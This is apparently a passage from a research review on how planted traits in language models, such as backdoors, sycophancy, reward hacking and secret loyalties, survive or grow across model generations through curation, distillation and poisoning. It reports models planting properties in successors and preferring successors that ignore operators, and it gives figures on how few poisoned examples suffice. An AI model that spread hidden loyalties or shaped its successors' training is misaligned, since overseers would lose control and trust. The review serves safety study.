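|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.1 | about 48 |
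| 60% | 1.2 | about 25 |
| 75% | 1.5 | about 11 |
| 100% | 2 | about 7 |

Going from 50 to 99 percent takes the same number of generations. If s is below 1, selection removes the trait. At s = 0.5, a trait present in half of all outputs falls to 1 percent of them in about seven generations.

Imperfect copying and human text slow the growth. While a trait is rare, its share changes by a factor of about a·r·s per generation, where a is the synthetic share of the data and r is the retention factor without selection. If r is 0.9, an s of about 1.11 is enough to cancel the decay. With faithful copying and human text that never shows the trait, the trait's share eventually settles at:

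x* = (a·s − 1) / (s − 1), provided that a·s is above 1

With a human share of 20 percent, this gives 40 percent for s = 1.5 and 60 percent for s = 2. The trait disappears if the human share is at least a third for s = 1.5, or at least half for s = 2.

### Loops in which people choose the training data

People already do some of this selecting. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures picked this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens if each new model trains on outputs that users chose.

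In their theory, a chooser picks one of K outputs, and the chance of picking output x is proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. If K is very large, each generation multiplies the probability of every output by e^r(x) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A trait that adds Δ to the reward therefore has s = e^Δ.

Selection is weaker when there are few candidates. Suppose the chooser sees two outputs at a time and, when only one has the trait, picks that one 60 percent of the time. Then e^Δ is 1.5 but s is about 1.2, so the trait needs about 25 generations to get from 1 to 50 percent, instead of the 11 it would need if s were 1.5.

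Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises in every generation by at least an amount proportional to its variance. It keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, so in the end only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start. So if a trait that the chooser doesn't care about appears in 1 percent of the first model's outputs but in 20 percent of its highest-reward outputs, it ends up in 20 percent of all outputs.

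They also showed that, with many candidates, t generations of curation give the same result as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for moving away from the original model has weight 1/t. The penalty therefore weakens with each generation, much as it does in continued DPO.

Real data limit the drift. Ferbach and colleagues proved a bound on it that holds when the synthetic share of the training data, a, is below 1/K, where K is the number of candidate outputs to choose from. If a planted trait never occurs in the real data, choosing among K outputs can multiply its share by at most K, and mixing in real data then multiplies it by a. The trait must therefore fade under the same condition, however strongly the chooser favors it. With four candidates and 20 percent synthetic data, it loses at least a fifth of its share in every generation. But the guarantee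 requires more than 75 percent real data with four candidates, and an even higher share with more candidates.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier labeled as airplanes. Within ten rounds of training on only the kept pictures, the generator's output had collapsed to airplanes.

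Someone who plants a trait could also influence the selection by voting for outputs that show it, or by flooding a site with such votes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested attacks on the selection step in CIFAR-10 loops and found that adding a limited amount of real data failed to defend against them. This is consistent with the formula for x*, in which a small share of human data lowers the level of a favored trait without removing it.

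### More than one chooser, more than one model

A model's owner and the public may prefer different outputs. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a theoretical loop in which the owner selects what the model learns from and the public then decides which of its outputs stay in circulation. If their favorite outputs overlap, only the overlap survives. If they don't, the owner's favorites survive and the public only chooses among them. The paper also proves that when the two sets of favorites differ, no such loop can preserve what each side alone prefers, give both sides equal influence and be independent of its starting point all at once.

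The odds calculation gives some reason to doubt the owner's advantage. If the owner's choices multiply a trait's odds by 3 and the public's multiply them by 0.5, the combined factor is 1.5 in either order. The advantage seems to come from the theory's separate assumption that the owner's selections train the next model directly, while the public's only add to a growing dataset. In a test with GPT-2, the public favored sentences of five or six words, the owner favored shorter ones, and the average settled at about four words. Adding the two effects would also predict an average between the two preferences. Whether a planted trait grows depends on the product of the two factors, so a trait that users mildly dislike can still grow if the developer's filter favors it enough.

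Users' preferences may also drift towards whatever the latest model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training loop in which they do. Without real data, any output can come to dominate permanently if it starts out common enough and close enough to what users already want. A trait planted firmly in the first model could meet those conditions. With enough real data in every round, the loop reaches the same final state from every starting point, so planting the trait makes no difference in the long run.

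Several models can also learn from one another's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators together, one for users who liked warm colors and one for users who liked cool colors. Half of each model's data was real, and half was synthetic pictures that simulated users had picked. The researchers then raised the picked share to 60 percent for the warm model. Its pictures became warmer when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other model. With a larger share from the other model, the extra picked data made its pictures cooler. Similarly, a filter that would remove a planted trait from an isolated model could fail if that model kept training on outputs from another model whose users liked the trait.

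### Consistency training on models with planted faults

All these theories assume that somebody knows what the chooser rewards. Language-model developers often let the model choose its own training examples, and then nobody may know what it rewards. Africa and Mani (2026) studied one family of such methods, consistency training, in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. These methods teach a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases a question, asks for another format or repeats the question. They need no human-written answers, so they are cheap to run at a large scale.

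Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, planted faults in 108 models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The faults were:

- reward hacking, such as writing code that passes only the given tests;
- emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior after narrow training, here on risky financial advice;
- a spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance";
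- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

In a typical run, the planted model answered 500 new prompts, a consistency method turned the answers into training examples, and the planted model trained on them. Five of the seven methods worked this way:

- Self-confidence keeps the answer to which the model gives the highest average probability, out of three.
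- Diverse decoding generates three answers with different settings and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if the model reaches the same conclusion in another format.
- Self-refinement has the model revise its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model grade its answer and puts the grade at the start of the training example.

The other two methods, bias-augmented and activation consistency training, use pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue that tends to trigger the fault. They train the model to produce the same answer or the same internal activations for both prompts.

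Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their counts for the four faults add up to 682. The table shows how the faults changed, in percentage points.

| Planted fault | Average rate before | Runs with a reduction, all seven methods | Average change, first five methods | Average change, plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | 72% | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Reward hacking | 76% | 63% | −9.1 | −7.1 |
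| Spurious correlation | 40% | 50% | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | 25% | +4.2 | −0.7 |

The difference between the faults is clear, but individual runs varied widely. Diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 28 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29. Sycophancy did not necessarily rise in the 75 percent of runs where it did not fall, since it may have stayed the same in some of them.

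Much of the rise seems to depend on whether the model has had instruction training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B without this training but stayed level in Meta's instruction-trained version. Most commercial models have had such training, so the average rise may overstate the risk for them.

The two methods that use pairs of prompts had larger effects, lowering reward hacking by about 50 points and raising sycophancy by 10 to 19 points. But the models they produced averaged only 26 to 28 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with about 52 percent for the other methods. Guessing gives 25 percent, so some of the fall in reward hacking may be due to lost ability.

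Earlier researchers had used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. An ordinary model usually answers the neutral prompt honestly, so training it to be consistent spreads the honest answer. Their models with planted sycophancy were often sycophantic even on the neutral prompt, so the same training spread the sycophancy.

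Each run covered only one round of training, so it corresponds to a single generation of a continued chain. Average sycophancy rose from about 78 to 82 percent, which is an increase in the odds by a factor of about 1.3. If the odds grew by the same factor every round, seven rounds would bring sycophancy above 95 percent. But nobody has tested whether the factor would stay the same, and an average over such different models is a poor basis for a forecast.

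### Do higher-scoring answers show the fault more often?

Africa and Mani proved a condition under which selection strengthens a fault. Suppose a model writes several independent answers to a prompt and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. The kept answer tends to score higher than a random one. So if the fault becomes more common as the score increases, or at least no less common, the kept answer is at least as likely to show the fault as a random answer is. Adding more candidates can widen this gap but not narrow it. If the fault becomes less common as the score increases, selection weakens it.

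The condition didn't explain most of their results. When they sorted answers by score, the rate of the fault usually varied by less than 10 percentage points from the lowest scores to the highest. In one case, reward hacking ranged from 47 to 56 percent. For reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, they also varied the number of candidates. All three methods they tried reduced reward hacking more with one candidate, and therefore no selection, than with 16.

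They then compared the consistency methods with plain self-training, in which the model trains on its single most likely answer to each prompt. Self-training also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it did not raise average sycophancy (see table). They conclude that training on the model's own answers alone suppresses some faults, because those answers differ from the model's usual output, and that scoring and selection strengthen sycophancy.

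The evidence for the second part of that conclusion is weak. The two methods that raised sycophancy most, self-refinement (8 points) and self-rewarding (6 points), don't choose among candidates. Diverse decoding, which does, was the only one of the five methods that lowered average sycophancy. Plain self-training also reduced sycophancy in only 30 percent of runs, about the same share as the consistency methods. Scoring and rewriting may strengthen sycophancy in some way, but the experiments don't show that selection is responsible.

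In a further test, closer to what developers do, Africa and Mani used an independent reward model, trained to recognize good answers, to choose among the planted models' outputs. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 points on average. The reward model's choices presumably contributed to the rise, since many reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, but Africa and Mani didn't report how the scores were related to sycophancy in this test.

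Even a weak correlation between scores and faults could matter over many generations of models. Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and a fault appears in 12 percent of the high-scoring answers and 8 percent of the low-scoring ones. A developer who keeps the best of every three answers gets a high-scoring one seven times out of eight, so the fault rises from 10 to 11.5 percent. This increase is hard to notice in one round, but it multiplies the odds of the fault by 1.17. If the odds grew by that factor every generation, a trait would go from 1 to 50 percent in about 29 generations.

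### Coherent and brittle traits

Africa and Mani explain why the faults differed by distinguishing coherent traits from brittle ones. A coherent trait stays much the same when someone rewords the question or samples another answer. A brittle trait depends on details that small changes disrupt. Agreeing with the user is a single strategy that works almost everywhere, whereas reward hacking in their models ranged from guessing test cases to repeating a question to satisfy a count. Training for consistency should strengthen coherent traits and weaken brittle ones.

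As evidence, they compared the training answers of an 8-billion-parameter model with those of a 70-billion-parameter model on the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this measures how much two models disagree, not how stable one model's behavior is. Also, the sycophancy prompts were all similar arithmetic problems, while the reward-hacking prompts covered many kinds of task, so some of the difference could come from the prompts.

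The largest models, with 70 billion parameters, behaved differently. In every run, consistency training increased their reward hacking, by 23 points on average, and reduced their emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack rewards more coherently. If so, the same fault can be brittle in a small model and coherent in a large one, which makes results from small models a poor guide to large ones. But these runs used only one random seed, and nobody measured the trait's coherence beforehand. Without that measurement, almost any result can be explained afterward by calling the trait brittle or coherent.

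The idea would be more useful if researchers could score a trait's stability before consistency training and use the score to predict the training's effect. A preference for owls that appears only with one system prompt would probably count as brittle, and a loyalty that a model expresses however someone phrases the question as coherent. Africa and Mani expect deliberate deception to be coherent too, but they didn't test this.

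### A judge's hidden preference

A judge model that scores outputs can introduce a trait of its own. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) showed that biased judges could pass traits to a neutral student by choosing between pairs of responses. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) found the same effect with scores alone. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with the average of several responses to the same prompt.

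The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. They wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, and a filter blocked the names of the animals in the experiment. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, with a system prompt or fine-tuning that made it favor one animal. It scored each list by the logarithm of the probability that it would have written that list itself. The student never saw anything the judge wrote.

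Kim and Choi trained students in pairs to isolate the effect of the judge's favorite animal. The two students in each pair had judges with different favorites, and the study measured whether the students' preferences moved apart in the expected direction. Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed because the students wrote too few valid lists, and 17 of the remaining 46 showed clear transfer.

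The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7 percent between the paired students. The animals students named changed in only two combinations, and those changes could be due to chance, given the number of tests.

The evidence that the judge's preference caused the transfer is stronger. In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and used the average score for both students. Training still changed the students about as much as before, but the preference no longer passed to them.

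They divide the transfer into four steps, any of which can fail:

1. The judge's preference must affect its scores. A judge that loves sloths, for example, tends to favor invented words that share letters with "sloth".
2. The lists that it favors must be ones whose reinforcement also shifts the student's preference for the animal.
3. The shifts must add up over the course of training.
4. The result must reach the words that the student would use in an answer.

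The second step depends on which models are paired. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges from the other model family or from judges with 8 billion parameters, even one from the student's own family. Those judges' preferences did affect their scores, but the judges favored different lists. Cloud and colleagues had found a similar restriction for traits passed through numbers that a teacher model generates.

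Some judges also passed on traits of more practical importance. In 12 further combinations, the judges were disposed to favor rude, harsh or persuasive answers, but again scored only numbers or invented words. At the end of training, six of the 12 showed a clear effect, but in two of those six the student had moved away from the judge's disposition, so a developer can't assume that a student will come to resemble its judge.

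The result is limited by its scoring method, which used exact probabilities. Many developers instead ask a judge to grade an answer against written criteria, and a grade from 1 to 10 contains much less information. The experiment also covered only 80 training steps and one generation. The same slight push could recur over more generations if a developer used a copy of the original model as the judge in every generation of a restarted chain. In a continued chain, the student would gradually move away from the judge's starting point, which might weaken the transfer.

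### When a quality filter is neutral

A filter leaves a trait's odds unchanged only if it keeps outputs with and without the trait at the same rate. A quality filter does this only if its measure of quality is unrelated to the trait. Discarding passages at random keeps both kinds at the same rate, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that random discarding hardly changed their language chains, while keeping the best passages did.

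A filter can fail the condition even if the trait isn't part of its criterion. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept the pictures that a classifier labeled with the most confidence, regardless of class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became increasingly uneven. When two thirds of the data in each round were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced, although the average confidence still rose. The reward behind OpenAI's goblins also favored them by accident.

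For a known trait, developers can check this by counting how often it appears before and after filtering, but detecting a small bias takes a large sample. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs show the trait and the filter keeps half of the others. It would keep about 50 of the 100 if it were neutral and about 55 if s = 1.1, but chance alone moves the count by about 5 in either direction. Detecting that bias with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 outputs.

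## Planted behaviours that appear only under rare conditions

A filter can change how common a trait is only if the trait shows up in the outputs. Some planted traits rarely show up because they depend on a condition, such as a particular name in the prompt. These traits enter the next generation's training data only when their condition arises. If it never arises while a model is generating that data, the lineage can lose the trait, even if every model copies its training data perfectly.

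### Secret loyalties

Secret loyalty is the conditional trait that causes the most concern. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. Possible principals include a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay, considers company leaders and states the main concern. Senior staff have direct access to the training systems, and a widely used model that served them could help a small group concentrate power or even stage a coup.

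The danger is greater if a loyal model helps train its successors. Retiring the model would then not remove the loyalty, and each new generation would probably be more capable and have more responsibility than the last.

No published experiment seems to have passed a secret loyalty through several generations of models. The closest is a ten-generation experiment by Vo and colleagues, but the trait it used was a fondness for owls, which does not serve anyone's interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that a loyalty to a politician persisted in a single model when examples of that loyalty made up only 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the training data. Most of the other evidence concerns simpler conditional behaviours and a single step from teacher to student.

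### Loss through silence

Suppose 1 in every 10,000 prompts triggers a model's planted loyalty, and the model answers a million prompts. If it acts on the loyalty whenever a prompt triggers it, the next generation's training data will contain about 100 examples of that behaviour. An ordinary model could have written the other 999,900 or so responses.

Those other responses give a Bayesian learner no evidence about the loyalty, because models with and without it would produce them with the same probability. If the condition never arises in the data, the posterior equals the prior, so a restarted chain returns to the prior in one step, however large the dataset is. Real networks can behave differently because a planted trait may slightly change unrelated outputs, as the owl preference changed number sequences.

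Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of loss in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained two small teacher models to refuse any request that contained a certain piece of text, called the trigger. The teachers refused 99 and 100 percent of these requests. Four student models of the same size or smaller then trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts. The students refused only 0 to 3 percent of requests containing the trigger, about as rarely as before this training.

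A broader trait did pass through the same kind of text. When the teachers had instead trained on questions from GPQA, a difficult science exam, their students' average score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 percent. That is only about ten more questions per student, but in a control with one of the students, ordinary answers from a teacher without the exam training produced no gain.

The refusals also passed on much better when Mansurov and colleagues had the students match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, again on ordinary prompts, rather than learn from text alone. The students then refused in 19 to 85.5 percent of cases with the trigger, though these figures are for the trigger that transferred best of the four. The probabilities carry more information than a written answer because they also cover words that the teacher nearly produced. Leaving the trigger out of the training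 prompts therefore protects a developer who trains on text alone better than one who has full access to the teacher.

### Why a tiny share can be enough

When the condition does appear in the training data, the number of examples may matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on ordinary text plus 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Without the phrase, the models wrote normally.

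The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. A developer who looked only at those percentages would probably consider the documents harmless.

Suppose a dataset has N responses, the condition arises in a fraction f of the prompts, and the model acts on it in a fraction x of those cases. The number of examples is then:

n = N · f · x

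If f is 1/10,000 and x is 1, a million responses contain 100 examples and 2.5 million contain 250. The share is 0.01 percent in both datasets, but only the larger one reaches the number that worked for Souly and colleagues. Adding nine million human documents to the million responses would cut the share to 0.001 percent but leave all 100 examples in place. To reduce the number of examples, a developer would have to replace model-written responses with human text.

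A strict threshold would also mean that the behavior either persists in full or disappears, instead of fading gradually. As long as n stayed above the threshold, each student would learn the behavior fully and pass on just as many examples. In a restarted chain, a single generation with too small a dataset would end the behavior.

The comparison between 100 and 250 examples is only rough, however. Souly and colleagues tested no number in between, and every planted document showed the same simple reaction to the same phrase. A loyalty would take different forms in different situations, and some examples would look like honest advice, so a student might need far more examples. But a model has already learned a lot about a famous politician or a large state, so it would not have to learn from the examples what benefits them.

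The gibberish experiment also covered pretraining, whereas many model lineages pass on traits through fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues partly addressed this gap by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on planted examples mixed with different amounts of clean data. Again, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data.

### What students inherit in one step

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, to insert advertisements for a fictional company into summaries of product reviews. They then trained a student with 2 billion parameters on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts. The advertisements appeared in 69.4 percent of the teacher's summaries and 76.9 percent of the student's, but never in either model's answers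 to other tasks. Teachers trained without the advertisements, and their students, never advertised the company.

This is a retention factor of 1.11, although the error ranges of about 10 and 7 points overlap. The rate also rose from teacher to student with other pairs of models and other planted habits, so some of the growth is probably real. But the condition was not rare, since review summaries made up 500 of the 5,000 prompts and the student saw about 350 advertisements.

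In a second version, Chaudhari and colleagues planted the habit across many tasks, and it spread further in the student. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher advertised in 5.6 percent of answers and the student in 33.4 percent. When a trait starts to appear under broader conditions like this, people are more likely to notice it, but the next generation of models also receives more examples of it.

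Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, examined whether students inherit the condition along with the behavior. They taught models from three families to give a fixed refusal whenever a request contained a short, meaningless string. Each teacher then answered 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string, and a smaller student learned from its answers and probabilities. They tested teachers and students on the same 120 instructions with the correct string, with six other strings of the same length, and with no string. They ran one version with the string at a fixed point in the prompt and another with its position varied. The table shows how often the models refused.

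| Model family and position | Teacher, correct string | Teacher, other strings | Student, correct string | Student, other strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama, fixed | 100% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma, fixed | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, varying | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama, varying | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma, varying | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |

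With a fixed position, all the students kept the behaviour, and the Qwen and Llama students reacted to wrong strings much less than their teachers did. With a varying position, Qwen's student refused no more often for the correct string than for wrong ones. Gemma's student kept most of the behaviour but reacted to wrong strings more often. A student can therefore show the same behaviour as its teacher under a noticeably different condition.

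Much of this came from the data rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same prompts with human-written answers and the fixed refusal after the string. When the string's position was fixed, the Llama and Gemma students learned the behavior almost as precisely as those that had a teacher. Only the Qwen student, which was the smallest, needed a teacher.

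When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the string, the behavior disappeared in all three families. For Qwen with a fixed position, 60 prompts with the string were too few to keep the behavior, and 150 were enough. The number of prompts with the string and their share of the set rose together, so it's unclear from this experiment which mattered. If the condition arose in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a set of 3,000 would most likely contain no examples, and a developer would need about 1.5 million prompts to collect 150.

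### Students that train on their own outputs

A student can inherit a conditional trait even if the teacher writes none of its training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and learns to match a fixed teacher's probabilities for each next word. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* with teachers that gave harmful answers in at least 85 percent of cases with a trigger and at most 10 percent without it.

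When 0.5 percent of the prompts contained the trigger, students in four teacher-student pairs gave harmful answers in 31.7 to 71.7 percent of triggered cases. At 2 percent, the rate reached 89.2 percent when teacher and student were both 3-billion-parameter Llama models. Three methods that train on fixed responses produced rates of 53 to 62 percent for the same pair.

Fu and colleagues then discarded every harmful response that the students wrote during training, and the behavior still transferred. Transfer fell sharply only when they removed the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. This is good evidence that the probabilities carried the trait, so filtering the text alone would not reliably stop it.

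*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports a limit to this in models that process both images and text. When few prompts contained the trigger, the teacher's probabilities were not enough to start the transfer. The lowest rate at which Fu and colleagues report transfer, 0.5 percent, is still 50 times the rate of a condition that arises in 1 of 10,000 prompts.

### Survival through clean training

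When training continues from a model that already has the trait, clean data that never include the rare condition tend to preserve the trait, because they do little to change how the model responds to that condition.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1 percent of which was planted. The planted text taught the models to issue an unwanted computer command under a certain condition. The researchers then trained the models on clean data, using SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, to be assistants that operate a computer.

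With the full 0.1 percent, the largest model issued the command on 92.0 percent of test prompts after SFT and 92.7 percent after all three stages. For a different condition, the rate fell from 13.1 to 10.5 percent. Models without planted text never issued the command. When the condition was absent, models with planted text issued it in at most 0.06 percent of responses.

A test prompt counted if the model issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. The average rate per attempt could therefore be as low as 8 percent for the first condition and about a third of a percent for the second. The rate per attempt matters more for a lineage of models because a developer usually collects only one or a few responses to each prompt.

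For the first condition, the final rate rose with model size, from 13.1 percent to 51.9 and then 92.7 percent. If this trend continues, experiments on small models understate how well conditional traits survive in large ones. But when Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, its planted behavior slowly weakened.

Hu and colleagues' results are also evidence against a universal threshold of 250 documents. Under the second condition, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts with 2,500 planted documents and on 20 percent with 200 times as many. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap suggests that a more complicated behavior needs many more examples to persist through several stages of training.

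### Passive and deliberate transmission

Any transmission in all these experiments was passive, since the teachers only responded to prompts the researchers chose. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that passive transmission should be strong for a model's general character, because training on an earlier model's answers amounts to telling the new model to be the same kind of entity. This effect would be much weaker for a trait that rarely appears in those answers.

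A model with a planted loyalty could deliberately pass it on if it writes or selects its successor's training data. The loyalty's absence from ordinary outputs would then do little to stop it from spreading, because the model could add examples of it no matter how rarely the triggering condition arose. The model's choices would also multiply the trait's odds, as a biased filter does.

Suppose such a model selects a million responses from a pool of five million, and 500 responses in the pool show the loyalty. A neutral selection would keep about 100 of them. If the model kept all 500, the loyalty would be five times as common in the selected data as in the pool, and the number of examples would exceed the 250 that were enough for the gibberish behavior. The examples would still make up only 0.05 percent of the selected data.

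Some evidence suggests that training can unintentionally give models preferences about their successors. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, its model family or its goal. The statements expressed no wishes. In one test, the models prepared a successor's training data, which contained six groups of examples, each teaching a different meaning of "I". The fine-tuned models raised the group that matched their own training to half of the data in 67 to 88 percent of responses, depending on what they identified with. The original models also raised one group in 67 percent of responses, but they had no group of their own to favour.

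In 96 percent of responses to another test, the original models chose a successor that would follow its human operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose such a successor in 41 to 46 percent. Hao and Ho asked hypothetical multiple-choice questions and trained no successors, so the results show stated preferences, not what the models would do with real training data.

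There is stronger evidence that models can shape a successor than that they are inclined to. In *RSI Control*, Zhou and Sehwag (2026) instructed leading models to plant a property in a smaller successor. The models succeeded in 36 percent of runs, most often when they wrote or chose the training data.

Deliberate transmission would continue only if each successor inherited both the loyalty and the disposition to shape training data. That disposition is also conditional, since it appears only when a model works on another model's training. A successor that inherited only the loyalty would pass it on passively, so the loyalty's survival would again depend on how often its condition arose.
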